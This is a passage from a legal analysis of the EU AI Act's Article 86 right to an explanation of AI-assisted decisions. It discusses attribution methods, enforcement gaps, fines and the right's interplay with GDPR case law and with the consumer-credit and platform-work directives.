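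The logs have a similar weakness, because they were designed for purposes other than explaining decisions to claimants. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page lists three: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to help the provider monitor its product after sale, and to help the deployer monitor the system in operation. A log could serve all three and still record the 0.74 without the amounts that make it up. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, the city may have none. Even if the city has logs, the minimum retention period is six months, so it may have deleted them by the time a claimant writes.

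Logs also tend to omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging focuses on events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, whereas many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody really exercised. In the resident's case, the logs might show that the caseworker opened the score at 9:14, and the payment software might show that she stopped the benefit at 9:16. The two-minute gap is suspicious, but the times do not show whether she read the tenancy agreement. The city therefore depends heavily on her notes to explain the system's role in the decision.

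The city still has to answer the resident if the provider supplies too little information. For example, the instructions may state only that scores above 0.70 indicate elevated risk, and the software may show a score with no breakdown. The city can ask the provider for more, and it can also rerun the resident's file with one address change instead of two and compare the scores. The rerun requires no access to the model's inner workings, but it does require the same version of the model and the data as they stood on 3 February. If the provider has retrained the model since then, the new score won't show why the old model gave her 0.74.

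When neither option works, the honest course is to give the caseworker's reasons and admit that the city does not know why the score was high. That probably falls short of Article 86, because the score was the only reason for the review, and the article has no exception for deployers whose suppliers told them too little. The vendor may have broken Article 13, and the market surveillance authority can pursue it for that, but the resident has no right to an explanation from the vendor. A city is in a much stronger position if it gets the vendor to agree, before signing the contract, to provide a breakdown of each score. Caseworkers also need the breakdown to interpret the scores, which they must be able to do to provide the competent human oversight that Article 26 requires.

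### Why two methods can give different reasons

The amounts 0.22, 0.15 and 0.07 are a feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs. In the city's model this is simple, because each input adds its own amount whatever the other inputs are. Models of this kind are called additive. More complex models have no amounts to read off, so developers calculate them afterwards with a separate method. One of the most popular, SHAP, compares the person with a reference group. For a person x with d inputs, it writes the model's score f(x) as

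f(x) = E[f(X)] + Φ₁(x) + Φ₂(x) + … + Φ_d(x),

where E[f(X)] is the average score in the reference group and each Φ is the contribution of one input. Another method, LIME, builds a simpler model that imitates the complex one around the person's case and takes the contributions from that. Counterfactual methods don't divide up the score at all. They search for a similar case in which the result would have been different.

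Even with the city's simple model, someone has to choose which counterfactual to report. The letter mentions the address changes, but the resident would also have avoided the review without the 0.07 for household size, which would have left her score at 0.67, or without the 0.15 for irregular income, which would have left it at 0.59. Household size ranks last in the attribution, yet it was enough to push her over the threshold. A city that would rather not discuss household size can truthfully report only the counterfactual about address changes.

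With a complex model, attribution methods can also disagree with one another, for example about how much of the resident's score is due to her irregular income. Take another invented model, in which the inputs interact. A reference claimant with no moves, a steady income and a small household scores 0.30. Moving adds 0.07 on its own, irregular income adds nothing on its own, and the two together add 0.37. The household again adds 0.07, so the resident's score is again 0.74.

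- **Nothing**, if the method gives the reference claimant an irregular income and changes nothing else.
- **0.30**, if the method starts from the resident's file and makes her income steady, which lowers the score to 0.44.
- **0.15**, if the method averages over the different orders in which the inputs could be added, as SHAP does.

All three calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things. A reader cannot tell which one the city used from a letter that states only that "irregular income contributed 0.15".

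SHAP also gives 0.22 for the moves in the new model, the average of 0.07 and 0.37. Its three figures are therefore the same as for the city's original model, although the two models behave differently. With a steady income, she would have scored 0.59 in the original model but 0.44 in the new one. If the new model registers only whether she moved at all, she would still score 0.74 with one move fewer. A resident who saw "0.22 for two moves" and concluded that one move would have added 0.11 to her score would then be wrong about the new model, though right about the original.

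*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows such disagreements on real data. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on Adult-Income, a dataset that describes people by 12 inputs, and explained one prediction about one person with four methods: two versions of SHAP, LIME and a method derived from counterfactuals. One version of SHAP attributed a large share to the first input, while the counterfactual method ranked the ninth input highest. They conclude that a complex model generally has no single true reason for an output, so whoever provides the explanation can pick a convenient one. That person can also adjust the method's settings, the reference group and the model itself.

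A comparison for one person shows that methods can diverge sharply, but not how often they do. The point about incentives is stronger and applies directly to Article 86. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a city that expects an appeal has reason to prefer the one that is hardest to attack, and the resident cannot check it. For cases where the deployer should not be free to choose the explanation, Bordt and colleagues recommend models that people can understand without a separate explanation method. The city's additive model is one of these.

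Even a single explanation method can mislead someone who reads its output in the natural way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, the 2026 paper that proposed explanation cards, shows this with models that predict heart disease. It plots how much SHAP attributed to age for a patient and the 50 most similar patients. In one plot, patients of almost the same age had both positive and negative values, so one patient's value revealed little about another's. In another, the values rose with age, which suggests that an older patient would be at higher risk, but raising only that patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The paper attributes this mismatch to other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, whose contributions may also change with age but do not appear in the plot for age.

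The same paper cites a 2025 mathematical result by Günther and colleagues that attributions for individual cases are informative only if the model is simple enough. This limits what the methods can reveal about a model, so better wording in the city's letter would not solve the problem.

There is less evidence on whether explanations help the people who receive them, and it gives little reason for confidence. Górski describes research in which lawyers read passages with markings on the fragments that had most influenced an AI's classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and arguments, were unsure what to make of the markings. A benefit claimant may find a starting value and three additions easier to follow than marked text, so the finding does not apply directly to such an explanation. More encouragingly, the paper on explanation cards cites 2024 work by VanNostrand and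 colleagues, which found counterfactuals easier to understand when they describe a range of values instead of a single point.

### Explanation cards, or reasons instead

An explanation card supplements an explanation with guidance on what a reader may and may not conclude from it. In the paper's example of a misreading, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her that she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it and reapply at 34. By then her age and income will have changed along with her balance, and a complex model may refuse her again. A card would include a warning about this. In the paper's card based on German credit data, the applicant learns that he needs savings of 100 Deutschmarks, that a larger amount would also be enough, that the advice no longer holds if he opens a checking account,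 and that a new job may alter the result.

The cards are meant to expose bad explanations, not fix them. If a counterfactual holds only for a tiny range of values, the card shows that it is nearly useless. The applicant still has no usable explanation, but he knows this and does not spend two years saving for nothing. The cards also shift the work to the provider, who can access and test the model, while the applicant has neither the access nor the skill. The paper leaves it to future user studies to test whether ordinary readers misinterpret explanations less often with a card. It concedes that cards for SHAP are more technical than cards for counterfactuals, which makes the SHAP cards a poor fit for most claimants.

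Górski's deeper objection is that technical explanations, however careful, answer the wrong question. People expect a judge to explain a decision by setting out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not by describing her brain activity. He wants the same kind of reasoning from a bank that uses a credit score. A judge who relies on an expert cannot just write that the expert has decided, and he thinks a bank should not be able to justify its decision just by citing a score. On this view, the third paragraph of the city's letter matters far more than the second.

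*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) adds that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of what they expected. The resident may want to know why the city stopped her payments instead of telephoning her first, which no attribution can tell her. The paper proposes systems that weigh arguments for and against a conclusion, because any legal reason can be overridden by a better one. This could work for systems that apply legal rules, but the city's model doesn't apply any, so the caseworker has to provide the argument for suspending the benefit.

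People can write a justification after the decision has been made, which is a weakness. Prajescu and Confalonieri themselves recall the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities' model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality for possible fraud. A letter that gave a family only a legal ground, such as a missing document, could have been accurate without revealing why officials had checked that family rather than its neighbours. The family would have needed to know how the model flagged people to learn that.

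Górski's conclusion is milder than his title. He reads the right to explanation broadly, as covering a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. Article 86 supports this only in part. It clearly requires the deployer to explain what the system did, but it does not mention the legal basis of the decision, which the Austrian manual lists only as a recommendation. However, the resident's payments stopped because of the rule on unconfirmed addresses, and it is hard to see how the city could describe the main elements of its decision without mentioning that rule.

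## How a person requests an explanation and what happens if it is refused

Under Article 86, a person has to request an explanation to get one. The resident has to know that an AI system scored her claim before she can ask the city about it, and she would not learn this from a letter that only announces the suspension.

### Finding out that an AI system was involved

Article 26(11) is meant to solve this problem by requiring deployers to tell people about such systems. This duty applies from 2 December 2027, like deployers' other duties. It is wider than Article 86 because it does not depend on how serious the decision is, so the city must also tell claimants whose payments it does not change.

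The text on the European Commission's page does not specify when or how the deployer must tell people that the AI system is being used. Recital 93, which is not binding, adds that the deployer should state the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and should mention the right to an explanation. A city that prints "we use AI to help assess claims" on its application form can therefore fairly argue that it has complied, although few claimants will remember the sentence two years later. In its manual for consumers, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, which also wrote the Austrian business manual, asks that every notice of a decision mention Article 86, because people cannot exercise a right they have never heard of. This is good advice, but neither Article 86 nor Article 26(11) requires it.

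The duty to inform people under Article 26(11) also applies to point 2 systems, as long as the decision relates to natural persons. A gas company can argue that closing a valve does not relate to natural persons. That is much harder to argue if an AI system protects the electricity grid from collapse by choosing which households to disconnect, and spares those that have registered medical equipment. If that system is a safety component under point 2, the operator must tell a disconnected customer about it, but Article 86 gives her no right to learn why it selected her. An operator that followed Recital 93 literally would also tell her, incorrectly, that she has a right to an explanation.

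### Making the request

The consumer manual contains a model letter in which the resident describes the decision, gives the date she received it and explains how it affects her. She then asks what the AI system contributed, which criteria and data were used and how heavily they were weighted, and whether a person reviewed the result. The manual advises her to write instead of telephoning, so that she has proof, and to enclose a copy of her identity document, though Article 86 requires neither. It also recommends invoking the GDPR's right of access in the same letter, because it is unsettled how the two rights fit together.

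The text of Article 86 on the European Commission's page contains almost no procedure. The legislators had an available model in Article 12 of the GDPR, which governs requests under data protection law.

| | Article 86 of the AI Act | Article 12 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | One month, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests |
| Form | No rule | In writing or by other means, including electronically; orally if the person asks |
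| Language | "Clear and meaningful", but no rule on which language | Clear and plain, but no rule on which language |
| Cost | No rule | Free, unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive |
| Named contact | None | None, but Article 13 requires contact details in the privacy notice |
| Reasons for a refusal | No rule | Within one month, with information on complaints and court action |
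| Review of the decision | None | None, but Article 22 gives a right to human intervention in many solely automated decisions |

The most serious gap is the lack of a deadline. The manual concedes that the law sets none and says an answer should come within one month, by analogy with Article 12 of the GDPR. A court might accept the analogy, but the city could reply that the legislators knew Article 12 well and chose not to copy it.

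Even a month may be too long to wait for an explanation. Suppose the resident receives the suspension letter on 23 February and national law gives her one month to appeal. She requests an explanation on 28 February, and the city answers on 27 March, within the month the manual allows but four days after her time to appeal ran out. She would do better to appeal at once and add her reasons later, if national law allows that. A court could also hold that an explanation must arrive in time to be useful. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, cites a Court of Justice ruling that supports this, *Ligue des droits humains*, which held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

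BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines under which a deployer that refuses a request must give its reasons within a short, fixed time. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Article 96 allows the Commission to write such guidelines, but the subjects it lists do not include Article 86. Guidelines cannot add a deadline that the law lacks. They could only state what the Commission considers reasonable, which would still help a claimant whose city has not answered for three months.

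### Complaining to the authority

Article 86 also covers decisions in which people take part, so the city cannot refuse to explain a decision on the ground that a caseworker took it. If it still refuses, the resident can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. She has better evidence than she had after the gas cut-off, because the city's refusal letter shows the breach.

BEUC recommends that people request an explanation first and complain if the answer suggests that the deployer has broken the Act, for example because nobody effectively oversaw the system. This order makes for better complaints, but Article 85 does not require it, so someone who already has grounds to suspect a breach can complain straight away.

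It is less clear what the authority can do for her. Its main powers, in Article 79, concern systems that present a risk, and a fraud model may work properly even if the city using it ignores requests for an explanation. The authority could treat the refusal as a breach that the city must correct, but that would stretch the wording, which is about bringing "the AI system" into compliance. A clear power to order an explanation would have to come from national law. *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026), the German consumer federation's commentary on the draft German law, made the authorities' competence for the right to explanation its first detailed point.

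The resident may also never learn what happened to her complaint. Under the GDPR, someone who hears nothing from the data protection authority for three months can take that authority to court. Article 85 of the AI Act sets no time limit and leaves the handling of complaints to the market surveillance authorities' own procedures.

Finding the right authority can also be difficult. A week before the 2 August 2025 deadline, some member states had not formally designated theirs, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025). Germany has since set up a central complaints office at its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards each complaint to the competent authority. But *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, notes that the law has no binding way to settle disputes between authorities over which is competent. Under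 recital 31 of the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, national authorities still supervise deployers outside the provider's corporate group. A complaint about the city's refusal therefore goes to a national authority, even if the EU's AI Office supervises the city's software supplier.

If the resident suspects that the use of household size disadvantages an ethnic minority, she can also approach the national equality body. If the documents this body obtains through the market surveillance authority are not enough to determine whether it does, Article 77 lets the body ask that authority to organise a technical test. This could reveal far more than the city's letter, but confidentiality rules apply to the documents, so the resident may learn only the conclusion.

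### Going to court alone or through an association

The AI Act is directly binding, so the resident can ask a national court to order the city to explain. She does not have to file a complaint under Article 85 first, because that article leaves judicial remedies untouched. National law determines which court hears the case, how long she has to bring it and who pays, but it must not make the right practically impossible to enforce.

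Few people will sue just to obtain an explanation, so the resident would more likely raise the refusal in her benefits appeal and ask the court to make the city disclose the score. She could also argue that the court should overturn the suspension because the city did not properly explain it. Article 86 does not provide for overturning a decision when an explanation is refused, so that argument depends on national law.

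Compensation is possible but uncertain. According to the consumer manual, Article 86 could conceivably be a "protective law" in Austria, which would allow people to claim purely financial losses from a deployer they have no contract with. The resident would have to show that she lost money because of the refusal, and not just because of the suspension. She might succeed if knowing that the city needed proof of her address would have led her to send it a month earlier.

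Consumer associations can sue under Directive (EU) 2020/1828, the Representative Actions Directive, which lets approved organisations seek court orders and compensation when a trader's breach of certain EU laws harms consumers. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to those laws. An association can have a practice stopped without proving that any particular consumer lost money. That rule would suit a case against a bank that refuses to explain any of its AI-based loan rejections.

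The directive does not help the resident, because a city that pays unemployment benefit is not acting as a trader. It also does not cover pupils at state schools or asylum seekers, and rejected job applicants probably cannot rely on it. Gas and electricity companies are traders, and one faulty cut-off can affect hundreds of their customers in the same way. Collective action would suit such a case well, but the point 2 exception means that an association would have no right to an explanation to enforce. The association could still sue a company that had failed to inform customers under Article 26(11), where that duty applies.

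### Fines for refusing

Some commercial guides put the fine for breaching Article 86 at up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* is an example. The consolidated text published by Osborne Clarke does not support this. Article 99(4) reserves those fines for breaches of the provisions it lists, which cover:

- the duties of providers, authorised representatives, importers, distributors and notified bodies;
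- certain duties to cooperate along the supply chain, in Article 25(2) and (4);
- deployers' duties under Article 26;
- the transparency duties in Article 50.

The list includes neither Article 86 nor Article 27. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight that a court would correct, because legislators amended the list in July 2026 to add the supply-chain duties and still left both articles out.

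Oddly, a bank risks a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover if it conceals its use of AI from loan applicants, which breaches Article 26(11), but not if it discloses the AI system and then ignores every request for an explanation. Similarly, a bank that gives the authority misleading information in reply to the authority's request risks a fine of up to EUR 7.5 million or 1% of turnover under Article 99(5), but that provision does not apply to a misleading letter to the applicant.

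Penalties for refusing an explanation therefore depend on national law. Article 99(1), as amended, requires member states to lay down effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for "any infringement" by operators, including deployers. *EU nations urged to ensure AI Act sanction regimes cover all potential breaches* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission had earlier urged governments to adopt a fallback clause for all violations, and specific sanctions for breaches of the right to explanation and of the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. The Commission probably would not have asked for specific sanctions if Article 99(4) already covered both breaches.

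Germany's implementing law, published on 28 July 2026, sets a maximum fine of EUR 50,000 for offences that the Act's own fines do not cover. Simmons & Simmons' examples of these offences include failing to carry out an assessment under Article 27, but not refusing an explanation. A German bank that refuses an explanation therefore risks a fine of at most EUR 50,000, if any, compared with up to EUR 15 million for concealing the system. The German law adds no duties for deployers beyond those in the Act, so it sets no deadline for giving an explanation either.

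If the resident lives in Germany, the law there provides for no fines against her city or any other public body. Simmons & Simmons question whether this is lawful. Article 99(8) requires member states to set rules on "to what extent" authorities can be fined, which arguably lets them choose the amount but not abolish the fines. The Commission also stressed in its 2025 note that enforcement must reach public authorities.

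### What residents need to use the right

Most of what residents need in practice is missing from the Act or left to national law:

1. Notice that an AI system was used: **yes**, in Article 26(11).
2. Notice of the right to an explanation: **only in a recital**, which is not binding.
3. Someone who has to answer: **yes**, the deployer, but without a named contact.
4. An answer they can understand: **yes**, in Article 86.
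5. An answer before the time to appeal runs out: **no**.
6. A guarantee that asking is free: **no**.
7. Reasons for a refusal: **no**.
8. An authority that must decide their complaint: **no**, it only has to take the complaint into account.
9. A penalty for refusing: **left to national law**.
10. A review of the decision itself: **no**, they need a separate appeal.

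## How data protection law and other EU rules limit or replace Article 86

Someone who meets all seven conditions in Article 86(1) can still lose the right under Article 86(2) or 86(3), which Górski reproduces. Under Article 86(2), the right does not apply to uses of AI for which EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, makes an exception or restriction, so the person may get no explanation at all. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. The person then relies on that other law, usually the GDPR, and is often better off under it.

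### Exceptions in EU or national law

Suppose the police search a man's flat after an AI system rates a piece of evidence against him as reliable. If national law lets the police withhold information that would endanger an investigation, Article 86(2) allows them to refuse him an explanation for as long as that law permits.

Article 86(2) does not list the purposes that can justify an exception, whereas Article 23 of the GDPR allows a law to restrict the right of access only if it pursues a listed aim, respects the essence of fundamental rights, and is necessary and proportionate. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a national exception to Article 86 must comply with EU law, including the proportionality test in the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A law that exempted every benefits office from explaining any of its decisions would probably fail that test.

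It is less clear whether the national law has to mention Article 86. The exception must "follow from" the law, and this wording is loose enough that an authority could rely on an official secrecy act decades older than the AI Act. It would be unwise to count on this, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) normally reads exceptions to rights narrowly. A confidentiality clause in a software contract between a vendor and a deployer is not enough, because a contract is not a law.

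### The GDPR's rules and the dispute over them

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

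The right to information in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person ask the controller (whoever determines why and how to process personal data) whether it makes such decisions about her. If it does, the controller must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her what the processing means for her and what consequences to expect.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed, as Górski describes the two camps. Supporters of a full right could point to recital 71, which lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. But recitals are not binding, and Article 22(3) lists the other safeguards from that recital but not the explanation. The wording of Article 15(1)(h) also matches that of Articles 13 and 14, which require controllers to inform people when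 they collect or obtain their data. At that stage there is often no decision to explain, so the phrase could be taken to mean only a general description of the system.

National courts sometimes took the narrower view. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights their systems applied across all cases. An applicant might then learn that income generally counted for half of the score, but not that a missed payment had decided her own case.

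### SCHUFA and when a score is a decision

The dispute mattered only if Article 22 applied, and credit agencies argued that it did not apply to them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a CJEU case usually known as *SCHUFA*, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

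The data protection authority of Hesse declined to intervene, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22(1) if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign, perform or end a contract.

The CJEU said yes. It divided Article 22(1) into three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
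2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so this was not in dispute.
3. **The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

The score therefore played a "determining role", and calculating it already counted as the decision. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency would not have to explain the score because it would not have made the decision, and the bank would be unable to explain it because banks generally do not know how agencies calculate scores.

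The ruling also affects whether an agency may produce such scores. The CJEU treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so an agency whose scores are decisive needs one of the three justifications in Article 22(2). The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

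The first of two open questions is how closely the recipient has to follow the score. A bank that turns down 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on them, and a bank that turns down 40 probably does not. The CJEU set no figure, and a rejected applicant cannot easily find out her bank's refusal rate.

It is also uncertain whether the ruling covers organisations that calculate and use a score themselves. AlgoSoc reads it as covering any fully automated part of a decision that plays a determining role, which would include a bank's own scoring software. This reading has support because the applicant is in the same position whoever runs the software, and banks could otherwise avoid the ruling by scoring in-house. The argument against it is that the CJEU was worried about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another uses it. A bank that does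 both has the information, and a court can ask directly whether its employee had any real influence on the result. Even on the broad reading, the resident's fraud score from the earlier example probably would not count as a decision to suspend her benefit, because it only opened a review that the caseworker could close.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and what the explanation must contain

The CJEU settled the older dispute in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing EUR 10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, relied on trade secrecy and lost in 2019. It had described its method to the customer only as giving certain social and demographic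 data "equal weighting". It provided nothing more after the ruling, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that she had received enough.

The information she did receive also conflicted with the assessment that the phone operator had used. It showed her credit as very good, whereas the assessment had found that she could not be relied on to pay EUR 10 a month.

An administrative court in Vienna had to determine what exactly the agency owed her, and appointed an expert. He wanted the agency to disclose:

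- the personal data behind each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

He also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these figures against it. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this kind of detail the GDPR requires, whether people must be able to verify what a company tells them, and what happens if the information is a trade secret.

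The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) GDPR contains a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. The Court reasoned that people cannot usefully exercise their right under Article 22(3) GDPR to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A description of how the system treats people in general will therefore rarely be enough, which makes the earlier rulings from Amsterdam and Austria hard to defend.

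The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation on its own, because most people would not understand either. But the controller must still explain the system, however complex it is. The CJEU suggested that it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could tell the customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. As with any counterfactual explanation, the controller could choose an example that suits its own interests.

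She has only a partial right to verify the information. She can check whether the agency's data about her are correct, and she can demand the assessment it sent to the phone operator. If that assessment differs from the one the agency showed her, the agency must explain why. That would have exposed the contradiction in her case. However, the CJEU did not give her a general right to enough information to recalculate her score, and her access to other people's scores would depend on weighing their interests against hers.

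Under the English text of the judgment, the data subject must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the agency used them. The press release is not binding, but the duty to explain the principles actually applied leads to the same result.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret of the controller or someone else. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A controller that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

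This takes the decision away from the company, which has the strongest interest in secrecy, so it cannot label everything secret and send the customer nothing. If an agency argues that revealing its weights would let competitors copy its model, a court could read the weights itself and order the agency to disclose only those that mattered most in the customer's case. The court could also find that a plain description is enough for her to contest the result.

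Article 86 has no equivalent procedure. It does not mention trade secrets, so a deployer that wants to rely on one must find an exception under Article 86(2). The EU's Trade Secrets Directive probably does not provide one, because it allows disclosures that EU law requires. A national rule like the Austrian one would also be open to challenge. The CJEU's ruling concerned the GDPR, but exceptions under Article 86(2) must also comply with EU law, and a rule that always favours secrecy would prevent any balancing of interests. Trade secrets would probably have to be weighed against the right to explanation case by case, as under the GDPR, but Article 86 does not specify who should do this. A court could, but the Act does not clearly empower market surveillance authorities to do so.

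### What remains for Article 86

AlgoSoc argued in April 2024 that Article 86 adds little to the GDPR. Under Article 86(3), Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides the right to an explanation. The CJEU had just widened the definition of an automated decision in *SCHUFA*, and an Advocate General had already read Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR as requiring an explanation of both the method and the reasons for a result. The argument became stronger in 2025, when the court adopted the Advocate General's view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and made it binding.

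The GDPR is also the better tool where it applies. Besides setting a deadline and requiring a free answer, it exposes a controller that ignores a request to a fine of up to EUR 20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. It already applies and has no exemption for older AI systems. So the woman ranked 212th, whom the employer rejected too early for Article 86 to help her, can already ask for an explanation under the GDPR if no human had any real part in the decision.

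AlgoSoc still concludes that Article 86 is worth having, for two reasons. The first is that it covers decisions in which people take part. If a public body uses an algorithm to flag suspected fraud and officials then investigate each case, Article 86 can cover the outcome, while the GDPR's right to an explanation normally does not. This group of decisions is large, and it will probably grow as organisations add human reviewers to comply with the AI Act's own oversight rules.

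The other reason is that the GDPR covers only personal data. AlgoSoc mentions systems that work with anonymised location data or aggregated statistics, for instance in managing workers. This gap is narrower than it sounds, because even a system that assigns shifts from sales forecasts needs data on who is available, and that is personal data. Decisions that affect people without using any data about them are more typical of infrastructure, where a system can cut off a building's supply because of a pressure reading. Article 86 could have been most useful there, but the point 2 exception excludes those systems.

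Which of the two rights applies depends on how much the human contributed to the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* points out that people may follow a computer's advice because it seems objective, because they lack the time or skill to question it, or because following it reduces their own responsibility. A decision that a caseworker approves without really reviewing it may count as solely automated and fall under the GDPR.

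The table assumes that each system is listed in Annex III and is new enough for Article 86 to cover it.

| Decision | Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully automated:** software rejects every job applicant below a cutoff, and nobody reads their files | Applies; the employer must explain | Applies only to anything the GDPR leaves out |
| **Decisively shaped by a score:** a phone company refuses almost everyone with a low score from a credit agency | Applies to the score; the agency must explain it | May cover the phone company's own part in the decision, if the company counts as a deployer |
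| **AI-assisted:** a caseworker sees a fraud score, investigates and decides for herself | Does not normally apply | Applies; the public body must explain |

In the AI-assisted case, the GDPR's ordinary right of access in Article 15 still applies, because it does not depend on whether the decision was automated. The claimant can use it to obtain the personal data that the public body used, including the score, but she needs Article 86 to find out how the score affected the decision.

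The words "to the extent" in Article 86(3) matter when the GDPR gives a right to an explanation of only part of a decision. In the phone company's case, the credit agency can explain why the customer's score was low, but not why the company refuses people with that score. The better reading is that Article 86 can still cover the company's refusal, because no other law gives a right to an explanation of it. A court could read Article 86(3) more strictly and hold that a right to an explanation of one part excludes Article 86 entirely, but then "to the extent" would add almost nothing.

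A person often cannot tell from the outside whether her right to an explanation comes from the GDPR or Article 86, which supports the Austrian consumer manual's advice to invoke both in one letter. The organisation should not be able to use each right as a reason to refuse the other. If it replies that the GDPR does not apply because an employee made the decision, it has largely conceded that Article 86(3) does not exclude her claim under Article 86.

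AlgoSoc also suggests that some people might do better to ask a national court for the technical documentation, logs and instructions for use. That might produce more detail, but it requires a lawsuit and someone who can understand the documents, whereas people can start with a letter under Article 86.

### Consumer loans and platform work

For consumer loans, the more specific Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, goes further than the GDPR. Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee takes the final decision. Consumers can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Member states have had to apply these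 rules since 20 November 2026.

Górski concludes that Article 86 therefore does not apply to credit scoring. This is largely right for ordinary consumer loans, but too broad for credit scoring as a whole. The bank employee in the earlier example, who refuses such a loan on an AI recommendation, will normally have to explain the decision under the directive instead of Article 86. But the creditworthiness entry in Annex III is not limited to loans, so it can also cover a landlord who rejects a tenant because of an AI credit score. The directive does not apply to tenancies, and it excludes mortgages. Article 86 can therefore still apply to tenancy and mortgage decisions, unless the GDPR covers them.

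A directive also has to become national law before a consumer can normally enforce it against a private bank. If her country misses the deadline, the bank might argue that EU law already provides the right and that Article 86(3) therefore excludes the one in the AI Act. A court should hesitate to accept this argument, because it would leave her with a right she cannot use.

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, gives people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers, a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must also name a contact person who can discuss the decision with them. If the platform suspends a rider's account or refuses to pay him, it must give him written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. He can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

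Where these rules apply, they provide much of what Article 86 lacks, and Article 86 adds little to them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law. The rules do not cover a supermarket employee whose manager uses AI to allocate shifts, because a supermarket is not a digital labour platform. She has to rely on the GDPR or Article 86.

### The GDPR has no point 2 exception

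Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR contain no exception for critical infrastructure. The AI Act does not change this, because its Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR's rules in place apart from a few provisions on the use of data. An electricity company therefore cannot refuse a GDPR request on the ground that Article 86 excludes its safety system.

National law can restrict the GDPR's right of access for reasons such as public security, if it meets the conditions in Article 23 of the GDPR. A member state might use this to protect details that would help someone attack a power grid. The point 2 exception in Article 86 requires no such justification and applies to every system in the category, whether or not an explanation would create a security risk.

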